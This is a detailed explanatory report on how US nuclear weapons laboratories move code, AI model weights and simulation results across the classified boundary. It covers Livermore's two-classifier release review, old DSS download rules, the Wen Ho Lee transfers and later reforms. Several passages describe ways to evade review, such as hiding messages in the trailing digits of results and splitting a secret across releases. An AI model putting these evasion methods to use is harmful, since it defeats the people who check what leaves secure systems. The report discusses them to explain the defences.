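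Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future*, a local newspaper article about a town hall on 3 December 2025, reports that the laboratory's director mentioned that Venado "is being moved" to a classified environment. This wording is the reporter's paraphrase of a spoken remark and conflicts with two earlier written statements from the laboratory, so it deserves little weight.

The move was therefore probably under way by early May and was complete by 29 July. Vox may have taken its August date from the date of the public announcement. The move may also have happened in stages, with the laboratory first allowing weapons research on the machine in August.

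The public statements do not make clear whether the weights reached Venado before or after it changed networks. Vox describes the weights being loaded first, then general science, then the move to the classified network. But Venado had done about a year of open research before any OpenAI model was on it, and "the system" that Vox describes as doing general science may be the supercomputer rather than o3. If the weights came first, the laboratory brought them across the boundary by moving the whole machine with the model on it. Otherwise, the weights went from the briefcases straight into a classified system.

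#### What a laboratory can check in a set of weights

Checksums work as well for weights as for source code. If OpenAI computed a checksum before packing the briefcases and gave it to Los Alamos separately, the laboratory could confirm that it had loaded the same file. It would still not know how the model would behave. A reviewer with enough time can read a physics program and follow each line, but nobody can read billions of numbers and tell whether a model will give a false answer to a particular question about plutonium. The main way to find out is to test the model.

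A model also needs ordinary software to load the weights and pass users' questions to them, so code had to go onto Venado as well. That code could carry the same hidden faults as the library in flow-2.1. Some common file formats for weights can contain instructions that a computer will execute when it opens the file, so importing weights can also mean importing a program.

Neither Vox nor the laboratory's announcements describe how Los Alamos inspected the weights or the software. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of o1, an earlier model in the series, and staff across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Laboratory staff would therefore have had some idea of how such models fail, at least on unclassified questions.

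Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the new system was immediately overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Users reach the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot, but Venado has no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot correct a fault or supply a newer version over the network as it does for its other customers. The laboratory has to import each replacement and decide again how much testing is enough.

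Moving a whole machine spares its users from importing their work file by file, but it takes the machine away from everyone on the unclassified side. According to Vox, Venado's move cut off several scientific projects that were still running. That was a big reason Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

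## Reviewing results before they leave

When a cleared user uses flow-2.1 to simulate a real weapon, the results stay on the classified side. If the calculation goes wrong, the programmer best able to fix it may lack the clearance to look at the run. The programmers who wrote the package may therefore still need some of the results, and somebody has to decide which numbers can leave.

### The status of an unreviewed result

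Until someone compares a new output file with a classification guide, nobody knows whether it is classified. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the file like an unreviewed program. The holder must protect it at the highest level it might have and mark it as a working paper, which takes no special authority. The holder dates the file, writes "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the front, and puts the highest level it might have at the top and bottom of every page.

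The 180-day limit on working papers restarts with each change. It affects results more than source code because output rarely changes after a run finishes. A group that wants to keep last year's results therefore needs a derivative classifier to review them, even if it doesn't plan to send them anywhere.

The duty to protect first and review later dates back at least to the Department of Energy's *Classified Matter Protection and Control Manual* (1999), since cancelled. Until 2018, holders had to submit a file for review only if they believed it might contain Restricted Data. The department dropped that test when it revised the Code of Federal Regulations that year, because a holder's belief "may be unreliable". It also raised the minimum protection for a file awaiting a decision from headquarters, from Confidential to Secret, reasoning that most Restricted Data is Secret.

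Section 1045.145 of the rule covers output from classified computers. Output needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper, or a final product that an authorised person has reviewed and marked. This lets people print and handle the output at its marked level, but not move it to an unclassified computer. All other output needs review "in accordance with § 1045.30". That citation looks like a clerical error, because section 1045.30 contains only definitions and the review procedure is in section 1045.125.

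The drafters may have dropped a digit. Elsewhere the rule cites section 1045.40 for marking instructions that are in section 1045.140, so here they may have meant section 1045.130, which covers how a classifier reaches a decision. The error probably changes little, because sections 1045.125 and 1045.130 both have a derivative classifier make the decision. The department may soon have a chance to correct it. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, sets the whole nuclear classification rule to expire in July 2031 unless the department extends it. The department planned to withdraw the May rule if it received significant adverse comments by the end of June.

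### "Protect as Restricted Data"

For decades the laboratories treated much of their unread output more leniently. *Lee Data Constraints Unclear* (Hoffman, 2000), an Albuquerque newspaper article on the Wen Ho Lee case, traces the practice to the late 1950s, when weapon designers worked with punch cards and checked their calculations on long paper printouts. Any page might contain a secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, created a handling rule called "Protect as Restricted Data", or PARD, so that scientists would not have to classify and lock up all this paper. Bob Clark, a physicist who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos until 1995, told Hoffman that the whole weapons complex did not have enough safes. In the 1960s and 1970s a code scientist might fill several boxes a week. The boxes piled up in the halls until someone declared them a fire hazard.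 After that, guards wheeled them to an incinerator once a week.

A Los Alamos security manual from 1995 defined PARD as a way to handle computer output whose classification was hard to tell at a glance, because there was so much of it and only a small part was likely to be secret. Broad (2000) quoted the definition in the *New York Times* article *Files in Question in Los Alamos Case Were Reclassified*.

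Department of Energy policy was to handle PARD as though it were Restricted Data, but practice at Los Alamos was looser. Scientists could leave PARD printouts on their desks overnight inside the secure area and did not have to record how they disposed of them. By comparison, under the department's 1999 manual, local security officials could let people leave classified papers unattended in a locked room for at most two hours, and only during working hours. On the Los Alamos computers, PARD files had access level 5, between unclassified files at level 3 and Confidential Restricted Data at level 6. Secret Restricted Data had level 9.

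The laboratory later extended the label from paper to electronic files. Ray Holmer, a cybersecurity official at the department, told Hoffman that the department had never intended this. The change made loose handling much more dangerous, because copying a disk full of results is far easier than carrying off a roomful of boxes. Department policy treated everything from a classified computer as classified until a review showed otherwise, but Holmer said, "Legally, we can't call it classified until it's undergone a classification review."

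The department ordered the laboratories to eliminate PARD by 30 June 2002. Los Alamos and Livermore had asked for that much time to classify the backlog and copy it to other media. Robert Henson, a former Los Alamos weapon designer, told Broad that the category deserved to be abolished because it was meant to provide both high secrecy and relative openness. Its real defect was that files got weaker protection because nobody had read them. Today's rule gives an unread file the strongest protection it could turn out to need.

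### How a text file leaves Livermore

A release at Livermore requires yearly approval from a division or department head, which most users do not have. They still have a TO directory on the classified FIS server, but FIS doesn't transfer anything they put in it.

The request form assigns each approved user to a pool of derivative classifiers. Each organisation in the laboratory that releases files sets up one or more pools. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide for reviewers, every member of a pool must be capable of reviewing anything its users submit, and all members have equal authority. Members may review files only from their own pool's users, and their access ends on a set date. Users can choose which member of their pool to ask, but they can't take a doubtful file to a more lenient classifier elsewhere in the laboratory.

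The release begins when the user copies a text file into the TO directory on the classified side. The file stays there until the user contacts a classifier, and they normally start by discussing its contents. The classifier then logs in to the FIS server, which opens a program called ADCTOOL, and uses that program to place the file in a review area that the user cannot reach. Otherwise, a dishonest user could submit a harmless file, wait for the classifier to approve it, and replace it with another before the transfer.

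ADCTOOL cannot display a file in detail, so the classifier sends a copy to another classified machine and reads it in a text editor. The reference version stays in the review area. A second classifier then confirms the review, either from a separate copy or by looking at the first classifier's screen.

If both consider the file unclassified, the first classifier marks it "pass". ADCTOOL then asks for the file type, moves the file to the collection area for the next tape, and records the outcome in a README file that the user can read. If the classifier marks it "fail", ADCTOOL deletes the file, overwrites the disk space it occupied, and records the failure in the README. The user loses only the submitted copy. After a pass, users collect the file from the FROM directory on the unclassified side. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory manual tells them to allow one to two hours for the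 transfer.

Livermore does not publish how long classifiers take to read a file. The two classifiers may need only minutes for a short file once both are free, but finding them may take longer than handling the tape. If the first classifier goes on leave partway through a file, another member of the pool can take over.

The laboratory's documents are inconsistent about whether a second reader is required. The step-by-step instructions for classifiers require one. Elsewhere, the same guide describes double review as an extra safeguard that departments may choose to add, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory request form mentions review by only one classifier. Under the computing centre's policy, a classifier who knows the system reads system data first, and an FIS classifier routinely does a second review. The step-by-step instructions are probably the best guide to current practice,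 since they are written for people carrying out a review.

A second reader is most useful when judging independently. Someone who looks over a colleague's shoulder will probably notice a weapon's name in a heading, but may not question the colleague's view that a certain quantity is harmless. When a classifier passes files, pressing the return key at the software's prompt selects all the files from that user, so a classifier who has read only three of four could release the fourth by accident.

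Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual*, in an older edition from after August 2002, describes how the laboratory cut its categories of user from four to two by suspending one for "Designated Unclassified Subject Area" and another for administrative information. The remaining users could either submit files for review or release nothing. The laboratory also abolished "permits", which had spared some files part of the review, in order "to enhance security". Each directorate regained the ability to release files only as it appointed new reviewers and revised its transfer policy. Releases still depend on people reading files, although imports have since become faster and more automatic.

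### Binary files, images and leftover data

The ordinary release route accepts only text files, and Livermore instructs its classifiers to fail any binary file. A text file is a series of codes for letters, digits and punctuation, so a text editor shows a reader nearly everything in it. Compiled programs, compressed archives and the native output of many simulations are binary files. A reviewer needs software designed for the file's format to read them, and sees only what that software displays. A programmer who imported flow-2.1 as one tar archive therefore may not be able to export results in the same form.

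Livermore does not give reasons for the ban, but *Trusted Download*, an older guide for defence contractors, explains the risks in detail. It comes from the Defense Security Service (DSS), which oversaw security at those companies and is now the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. "Trusted download" was the agency's term for taking less sensitive files off a classified computer. The guide implements requirements from February 2006 and discusses Windows 95, so it is a historical document.

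DSS authorised five electronic formats: plain text, web pages and three kinds of image. A contractor could use another format only if the government customer accepted the extra risk in writing. The guidance told reviewers to assume that any unintelligible data in a text file was classified, and to treat non-text files other than graphics the same way. It also gave workarounds for common problem files.

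| File | What the contractor had to do |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Review the source code, transfer that, and compile it again on the other side |
| Binary database | Export the data as plain text and review the text |
| Compressed archive | Review and transfer the files uncompressed |
| Presentation slides | Ungroup and move every object to find anything hidden, then save each slide as a flat image |
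| Word-processor document | Reveal and review hidden text, comments and tracked changes, then save again in an authorised format |

The last two entries concern information that is in the file but not on the screen. A text box can sit behind a picture, and a word processor's quick-save feature could leave deleted sentences in the file. DSS's general rule was that contractors should convert a file to an authorised format and then review it, but they had to review drawings and slides before converting them. Nobody can edit a classified label out of a slide once the slide has become a flat image.

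Data can also sit outside the file. Disks store files in fixed-size blocks called clusters. If a cluster holds 4,096 bytes, a 5,000-byte file takes up two clusters, or 8,192 bytes, and leaves 3,192 bytes of what is called slack space. Some old operating systems filled this space with whatever was in the computer's memory, which on a classified machine could be part of a secret file. Someone who copied the file to a floppy disk could carry those bytes out without seeing them. DSS required special copying procedures for these systems and brand-new disks or tapes for every transfer.

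This kind of slack space is less of a concern for Livermore's service because users submit files through a file-transfer program that sends only a file's contents. But the old problem shows why a reviewer has to consider how a file is transferred as well as what it displays.

Images and movies leave Livermore by a separate route, with classifiers designated for visual material. The laboratory does not describe the procedure publicly. Images are binary files, and judging them takes a different skill, because the reviewer has to recognise a revealing shape where there may be no words or numbers. There may also be many images to review, since one minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800. DSS warned that a single GIF can hold several pictures, that at least one common viewer did not show them all, and that some graphics files carry annotations visible only in specialised software.

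### Unclassified, declassified and cleared for publication

A "pass" at Livermore means that a file has been judged free of classified information and may move to an unclassified computer. Declassification and publication are separate decisions, which the Code of Federal Regulations assigns to different people.

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| An unreviewed file contains no Restricted Data | A derivative classifier with expertise in the subject |
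| A file marked as Restricted Data no longer contains any | A person to whom the Department of Energy has given declassification authority |
| A document on a potentially classified subject may go to the public | The director of the department's classification office, or a department official with delegated authority |

The first two decisions are different, even though both end with an unclassified file. The marks on a working paper are provisional, so a classifier who finds nothing secret in it isn't reversing anyone's decision. But if a classifier has already determined that a report contains Restricted Data, another classifier who disagrees can't simply remove the marking.

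Declassification can also apply to a fact rather than a file. Only the director of the department's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security can declassify a piece of Restricted Data, after considering whether publishing it would help an adversary. For some military information, the Department of Defense must also agree. People with declassification authority can then apply the change to the files that contain the fact. They do this one file at a time, because Restricted Data never loses its classification automatically.

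A leak doesn't declassify information. A number from a classified run may still be classified after it appears on a public website, so users can't assume it is safe to release, and a file that repeats it needs the same review as any other. People with access to the classified information must not comment on whether the published number is right, since that could help an adversary work out which of many published figures to believe.

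An author sometimes wants only the harmless part of a classified report. A derivative classifier may remove the Restricted Data for internal use if the report came from the classifier's own agency and has portion markings. A classifier must then review what remains. Reports containing Restricted Data do not need portion markings, so many may not qualify. Writing the unclassified results as a separate file from the start is usually simpler.

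The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory form warns that FIS review does not replace the review that a department order requires before a document leaves the laboratory. This second review can matter even for an unpublished file. The student who wrote half of flow-2.1 is at a partner university, outside Livermore, so the cleared colleague who retrieves a results file on the unclassified side may not be free to e-mail it to the student right away.

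### A table of numerical errors

The programmers of flow-2.1 want to know whether their program loses mass. The real object loses no mass, so any loss in the calculation is a numerical error. A cleared colleague runs the same classified problem three times, halving the cell width between runs, and writes down the results. The figures here are invented.

| Run | Cell width | Cells across the wall | Mass lost | Share of mass lost |
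|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm | 10 | 400 g | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1 mm | 20 | 100 g | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 mm | 40 | 25 g | 0.05% |

A reader can work out the wall's thickness and the part's mass from this table, although it names no weapon and seems to be entirely about software. Ten cells of 2 millimetres each make the wall 20 millimetres thick. A loss of 400 grams that is also 0.8 per cent of the total means the part has a mass of 50 kilograms. No single column reveals either fact, so this is a case of classification by association. A classifier who does the arithmetic should fail the file.

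The colleague can cut the table to the run number and the share of mass lost, with a note that each run used cells half as wide as the one before. The programmers can still see that the error falls to a quarter each time the cell width halves, as it should with many standard methods. If the shares had been 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent, the error would only have halved each time, and the programmers would have had reason to look for a fault.

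The shorter table reveals neither the wall thickness nor the mass, but the classifier still has to find guidance that covers it. The error measures how well the program keeps track of mass, not how closely the calculation matches a nuclear test. A table of differences between calculated and measured yields would be much more sensitive, because it would show how far the designers can trust their code and, like the normalisation factors in Code K, could reveal test results.

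If a guide covers numerical errors of this kind, the two classifiers can approve the file and the programmers may have it the same day. A classifier who finds no such guide cannot use common sense to decide. The question may go up to the director of the classification office, who has 30 days to point to existing guidance that classifies the table, or 90 days to report a new decision. Until then, the colleague has to protect the three percentages as Secret Restricted Data.

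If the classifier decides that the table is classified, the colleague may challenge the decision. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the agency 60 days to respond and forbids retaliation. A programmer trying to fix a fault will seldom find a challenge worthwhile, because it would normally be quicker to reproduce the fault on an unclassified stand-in problem, if one triggers it.

### What a reader catches and what a reader misses

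Human review works best on short files whose meaning is plain. A classifier can notice a material's name in a column heading or a project name in a file path, and can ask what a number means and where it came from. In the table of errors, the secrets appear only after a multiplication and a division, but a reader who knows how simulations work has a fair chance of spotting both steps. The opening conversation between user and classifier is therefore valuable, even though Livermore's guide treats it as a custom.

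A one-megabyte text file, which is small for a simulation log, fills about 500 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need nearly 17 hours to read it, and the second classifier would need just as long. The Atomic Energy Commission created PARD in the early decades of weapons computing because the laboratories had too much output to classify, and computers now produce far more. In practice, users have to select a few numbers for release.

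Sampling is a poor substitute for full review. The only method DSS considered "SAFE" was to print a file, have a knowledgeable person review the paper, and scan it into the other computer. Yet DSS required reviewers to read only 20 per cent of a large printed document, though it told them to read electronic files in full. If one page is classified, a random sample of 20 per cent has a four in five chance of missing it. Even with ten classified pages scattered through a long document, the chance of missing all of them is about 11 per cent.

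A reader can also miss a secret when it is split between releases. In March the colleague might release the shares of mass lost, and in June the losses in grams. Two different classifiers might each pass a file that is harmless on its own. The second classifier would have to know about the first release to notice the problem. DSS required contractors to record what each transfer contained, who made it and when. Livermore's reviewer guide describes the README, which tells the user whether each file passed, but it describes no step in which a classifier compares a new file with earlier releases. The laboratory may keep records of earlier releases without describing them to users.

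Reading the results is least effective against someone who hides information on purpose. A file of 1,000 results with ten digits each looks like ordinary output, and nobody expects the last three digits to mean anything. A dishonest user could replace those digits with a message, using two digits for each letter, and send out 1,500 letters, or about 300 words. Both classifiers could read every line and find nothing wrong. Rounding each result to three digits would destroy the message and usually remove little that the programmers need, but Livermore's published instructions do not include this step.

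The rule requires classifiers to repeat their training every two years and each agency to periodically examine a sample of their decisions. These checks can reveal that a classifier misunderstands a guide, but only after the affected files have left. They also cover only files that somebody submitted for review, and a user who could relabel a classified file as unclassified might avoid the classifier.

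## The Wen Ho Lee case and the user's power to relabel files

In the early 1990s, a weapon scientist at Los Alamos could move a file off the classified computers by marking it as unclassified, without showing it to a derivative classifier. Wen Ho Lee, a specialist in fluid flow who worked on weapon codes, used this power to put a large part of the laboratory's design software on a network connected to the internet. His lawyers admitted the transfers before he was charged but denied any criminal intent, according to *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Reno and Freeh's (2000) joint statement to two Senate committees.

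### Four partitions and one file store

Los Alamos divided its computers into four colour-coded partitions: Open (green), Administrative (blue), National Security (yellow) and Secure (red). Lee's case involved only green and red. Green machines were used for unclassified work, and their users needed no clearance. Red machines were used for both classified and unclassified work, and all their users held Q clearances.

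Until 1995 the partitions shared one archive, the Common File System. According to the federal indictment filed in New Mexico, every file in it had a colour and a classification level. People on red machines could open green files, but people on green machines could not open red ones. Software therefore protected a warhead's input deck in the archive by enforcing the file's label. In 1995 the laboratory split the archive into a green system and a red one on separate networks.

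Scientists often moved unclassified problems to the red partition because it had more computing power, ran them there, and brought the results back. Los Alamos called moving files back "down-partitioning". Users could do it only from a red machine, and first had to verify that the file contained nothing classified.

The user first saved the file in a red directory with the instruction "CL=U" (classification level unclassified). The user then down-partitioned it on a computer called Machine C and saved it in a green directory. Neither the indictment nor Reno and Freeh mention another person or the software examining the contents.

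### What Lee moved in 1993, 1994 and 1997

In 1993 and 1994 Lee assembled 19 archives of source code, input decks and physics data files on the green side. They held about 806 megabytes, or some 400,000 printed pages. The work took him nearly 40 hours over 70 days. He spent part of that time on failed attempts, because the computers had default settings to prevent accidental transfers. These settings slowed him down but could not stop him, because he was entitled to override them.

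Lee then copied most of the archives to portable tapes. Scientists in X Division, the weapon design division where he worked, did not yet have their own tape drives, so they needed a computer specialist's help to make a tape. Lee instead went to a colleague in another division, whose workstation could reach only the green partition. *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Dat, 2000) reports FBI testimony that the colleague showed him how to make tapes and left him a login name and password on a piece of paper. The workstation was in a trailer whose doors were often open day and night.

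By 1997 Los Alamos let users attach tape drives directly to the secure system. Lee made another tape that year, with the newest code for designing primaries, and didn't have to relabel anything or use the green network.

### How the transfers came to light

In 1993, Los Alamos's software for detecting unusual computer use, Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording (NADIR), flagged Lee's transfers. An official who knew of the alert neither acted on it nor told counterintelligence staff, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

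The Department of Energy replied that NADIR flagged an average of 180 users a week, and that many scientists were moving data at the time because the computer systems were changing. At that rate, staff would have had to check more than 9,000 alerts a year. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested comparing the alerts with a list of people already under investigation. That would have left fewer alerts to check, but it could have caught Lee only from 1994, when the FBI opened an inquiry into his contacts with a Chinese weapon scientist.

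Investigators discovered the files in March 1999, when Lee agreed to a search of his offices during an FBI investigation into a separate matter, a suspected leak about the W-88 warhead. Agents found a printed sheet listing files in a directory called "kf1". An X Division physicist saw that the directory was on the open side and that the file descriptions referred to weapon design. When he tried to open the files, most were gone. Lee had deleted more than 360 files in January and February. Two days after he began, he asked the computer help desk why deleted files were "not going away".

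Los Alamos staff recovered the contents from the archive by the end of March. The computers had logged each step under Lee's user number, so once investigators knew where to look, they could reconstruct transfers that were more than five years old. But the files had been on the open network all that time.

### The charges and the dispute

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999. He faced life in prison and spent 278 days in jail, much of it in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information and was released. Judge James Parker apologised to Lee for the conditions of his detention and said that the executive branch had misled the court.

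The government argued that the collection could do serious harm because it was so complete. Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had no direct evidence that Lee gave secrets to a foreign government, and inferred his intent from his actions. He had gathered whole sets of files that scientists rarely used in full, including many outside his own work. He had also removed classification markings from three documents, looked for jobs overseas, and deleted the files after learning of the FBI's interest in him.

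Lee's lawyers disputed both the harm and the intent. Lee's *Memorandum Concerning the Use, Relevance, and Admissibility of the Information* (2000) said that virtually all the information was in the open literature or easy to derive from it. It added that some files were flawed, that the codes were hard to use without manuals he had not copied, and that all the material related to his job. At a detention hearing, his lead lawyer, Mark Holscher, suggested that Lee may have wanted to avoid opening and closing a safe every day, and said that three passwords protected the files. Younger answered that passwords hardly mattered on a system open to the public.

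Convenience might explain the copies on the green network, but it does not easily explain the tapes, or the further copies that Lee admitted to only during the plea negotiations. Seven tapes were missing at the time of the indictment, and the admission meant there could be 14 or more. The government's account also had a weakness, because its lead FBI agent had to correct his testimony about what Lee had told the colleague with the tape drive. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that neither Lee nor the government had the credibility to give a definitive account, and Lee's motive remains unknown.

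#### Were the files classified at the time?

When Lee copied the files, Los Alamos was treating them as "Protect as Restricted Data", the label for unread computer output. Officials assigned the Secret and Confidential levels cited in the indictment only after the laboratory had fired him. The Associated Press' *Evidence suggests material downloaded by Lee was not classified* (2000) quotes Steven Aftergood, a classification expert at the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that the label suggested "potentially lesser sensitivity" but that "an argument can be made both ways".

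The government had the better argument about whether the information was classified, because weapon design information is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it. A weaker label could not make a design code unclassified. But the label was relevant to Lee's state of mind, which the prosecution had to prove. A jury might reasonably have asked why he should have treated the files as the country's greatest secrets when his employer did not.

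The label also fitted the codes badly because programmers write source code themselves and can find out what it contains, unlike bulky output. Los Alamos relied on labels to keep secrets off the green network, but it had mislabeled some of its most valuable software even before Lee changed the labels.

### One person made every decision

Lee chose the files, judged them unclassified and sent them out without needing anyone else's agreement. The computers acted on the label he entered. This was a design fault whether he was a spy, a careless scientist or something else. Livermore's published procedure for releasing text files divides the same decisions among several people, including two classifiers.

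| Decision or step | Los Alamos, 1993–94 | Livermore's published procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for a release | Any Q-cleared user of the red partition | Users whose division or department head approves them each year |
| Who judges the contents | The user | A derivative classifier, whose finding a second one confirms |
| Who sends the file out | The user | The first classifier |
| Can the user swap the file after the judgement? | Yes | No, the user cannot reach the review area |
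| What kind of file may cross | Archives containing many files | Text files, with a separate route for images |

Lee's archives would almost certainly have failed such a review, because they contained complete, undisguised weapon codes. Reviewers would not have needed to read everything, since the size of the request was reason enough to ask what it was for. At two minutes a page, reading it all would have taken each classifier more than 13,000 hours, or over six years of full-time work.

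Involving a second person helps only if that person makes an independent judgement. Two people gave Lee access without making one. A colleague lent him a password as a favour, and a help desk worker routinely restored his access to a secure X Division server in January 1999, not knowing that officials had withdrawn it less than two weeks earlier. A classifier has a duty to ask what is in the file, which makes it harder to approve a request out of politeness.

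Even a perfect review would not have stopped Lee from making the 1997 tape. He used a drive attached to the secure system, so the files never passed through a point where a reviewer could have seen them.

### What the laboratories changed in 1999

On 2 April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended classified computing at all three weapons laboratories for two weeks. During the shutdown, the laboratories put tamper-proof seals over hard drives and began requiring two people to authorise any transfer to an unclassified computer, according to *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (Richardson, 1999). He also ordered them to scan unclassified files and outgoing e-mail for classified content.

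Fred Upton, who chaired a House hearing that October, said that federal inspectors had identified the risk of unauthorised transfers five years earlier. The laboratories and the department had replied that computer security was not worth the cost. The hearing record, the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000), shows that the three laboratories had by then responded in different ways.

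- Sandia was writing procedures that required a derivative classifier to review the material. Two Q-cleared people had to control each transfer, one of them from a programme with extra reliability checks. Transfers had to go through specified points and leave a log.
- Los Alamos had allowed no electronic transfers from classified to unclassified systems since April, and was still working on a two-person policy.
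- Livermore had put seals on its classified computers and reported "rigorous new procedures" for transfers, without describing them.

Sandia's procedure addressed the fault in the Lee case most directly because it specified who had to judge the contents. A rule that only requires two signatures prevents one person from acting alone, but the second signer could be a colleague who knows nothing about classification.

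Sandia also reported early results from its e-mail scans, in which fewer than one in 10,000 messages from high-risk areas caused concern, and those were at the Confidential level. This suggests that obvious leaks by e-mail were rare, but a scanner that searches for classified content would probably miss anything a sender had disguised.

### From networks to disks

Before the 1999 reforms, only rules stopped an employee from walking out with classified computer material in a briefcase, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Sends Experts on Chinese Spying to Los Alamos Lab*. The department planned to require incompatible disks for classified and unclassified machines in the same work area. But most of the new controls concerned networks, and the next failures at Los Alamos involved objects a person could carry.

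In August 1999 inspectors gave Los Alamos their highest overall security rating. By the following summer, hard drives belonging to a nuclear emergency team had gone missing there. In *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000), the laboratory's director told Congress that his first reaction was to ask "how could this happen at Los Alamos after all the events of last year?" Baker and Hamilton's *Science and Security* (2000) said the response to the loss had a "devastating effect" on morale and productivity, and warned that perfect security is useless to a laboratory that can no longer do advanced science.

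In May 2004 the Department of Energy announced plans for workstations without disks. Less than two weeks later, Los Alamos reported a missing disk, according to Nextgov (2004). In July an inventory found that two more disks, both portable Zip disks, were missing. The safe that should have held them stood in a hallway near a soft drink machine. Eleven employees had the combination, and the official custodian could not see the safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*.

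The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004) announced a halt to work with classified removable media at all the department's sites until each could complete an inventory and name the people responsible. Investigators later concluded that the two Zip disks had never existed and that staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks nobody had made. The laboratory's records were so poor that it could not tell whether a disk had been stolen or had never existed.

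The laboratory did lose classified material in 2006. That October, police on a drug investigation at a home in Los Alamos found classified documents and a USB drive that a contractor's employee had taken from the laboratory. She had copied classified files onto the drive, much as Lee had used a tape drive in 1997, and no release review prevented her from doing so.

Los Alamos National Laboratory responded to the risk from portable media with a "Diskless Conversion Project", which stopped classified computers from writing to such media. The National Nuclear Security Administration ordered the laboratory to make all its classified computing diskless. Without disks, users have to send files through a network, where the laboratory can require a review and keep a log.

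The change also makes the network's own controls more important. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Information Security* (2009) that Los Alamos had several lapses in controlling information on its classified network. The laboratory had spent more than $400 million running and supporting that network since fiscal year 2001, yet officials told GAO that they still lacked the resources to reduce the risks.

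### An insider who hides the data

Even if a laboratory removed every disk drive and had two classifiers read every release, a dishonest user could still hide a message in the last digits of a table of results, and both classifiers would approve it. On this view, double review stops careless people and clumsy thieves but not a capable spy.

The Department of Energy accepted a similar point about its system for tracking classified documents. In a partly redacted *Interim Report*, it said that an authorised person intent on espionage could still make unauthorised copies, but that tracking would deter some people and improve its chances of catching others. Double review has the same benefits. A spy has to bring each file to a classifier, who may ask what it is for. If the laboratory keeps a copy, investigators can examine it again years later, as they did with Lee's deleted archives.

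Review cannot catch every hidden message, but it makes stealing a whole design library very hard, because a small release can hide only a little data. A table of 1,000 results can hide about 1,500 letters in its spare digits. Lee's 806 megabytes would have filled more than 500,000 such tables. Even if he had first compressed the files to a tenth of their size, he would have needed over 50,000 releases, or ten a day for more than 14 years. This protection works only if the laboratory also limits how much each user can release, because a very large file of results could hide much more.

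The reply does not work for small secrets. The thickness of a part or a single test result is only a few digits long, so a designer could hide it in one table. Classifiers can make this harder by rounding the results or choosing which ones to release. But a cleared designer can also memorise a number that short and walk out with it, so the laboratory has to rely on the designer's honesty for the smallest secrets, whatever it does about files.

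## Developing one code on both sides of the boundary

A review strict enough to catch Lee's archives also slows an honest programmer who only wants to know why a run failed. New code can enter Livermore's classified network in minutes, but a classifier must read any result before it leaves. A programming team therefore has good reason to find its mistakes on the unclassified side, where everyone on the team can read the output and try again immediately.

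### Open libraries

*Migrating to Heterogenous Computing* (Richards, 2021), a talk on preparing Livermore's software for new supercomputers, describes codes with millions of lines, which teams of 10 to 20 or more people have worked on for at least 15 years. Each code depends on 10 to more than 60 libraries, which are packages of routines that other programs can call.

Many libraries do work that has nothing to do with weapons, and Livermore develops several of its own in public. MFEM is a library for solving equations on a mesh. Spack downloads a program and the packages it needs, then builds them for a particular machine. Flux divides a supercomputer's time among its users' jobs. Farber, a technology consultant writing for a federal supercomputing project, reports that the nuclear weapons programme funds this work because it needs the same tools as other large computing centres.

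RAJA, another of these libraries, shows how a team can move work out of the classified network. A simulation spends much of its time in loops, which repeat one calculation for every cell. Ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs) need different instructions to run a loop efficiently. With RAJA, a physicist writes the calculation once, and a separate setting determines whether the computer runs it one cell at a time, across several processor cores or on a GPU. When a new kind of GPU comes out, the library's developers add a setting for it. They can test the setting on a loop that adds two lists of numbers, without seeing any weapons physics. AMD, which makes El Capitan's processors, contributed RAJA support for its GPUs.

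Outside users also find faults that laboratory staff would otherwise have to find. When Farber wrote, Spack offered more than 5,900 packages and had over 900 contributors.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells staff to put material through its release review before placing it on GitHub, a commercial code-sharing site, even in a private project. The policy covers both the first version and later contributions, and it bars classified and export-controlled files. A programmer who improves RAJA while working on a weapons code has to separate the improvement from that code.

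Open libraries also make imports riskier. *A Secure Future for Open-Source Computational Science and Engineering* (Milewicz, Carver and colleagues, 2022) warns that one vulnerable package makes every program that uses it vulnerable. An attacker could take over a contributor's account, or publish a malicious package with a name similar to a popular one's. In 2022 Milewicz, Carver and colleagues knew of no reported attack that had used research software as its main route. Even so, someone who imports a code with 60 libraries is vouching for software written by hundreds of people they don't know.

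### Stand-in problems

Testing a library shows that its routines work, but not that the whole program gives sensible answers. To test the whole program, a team needs a stand-in problem that uses the same physics as a weapon calculation but not a weapon's dimensions.

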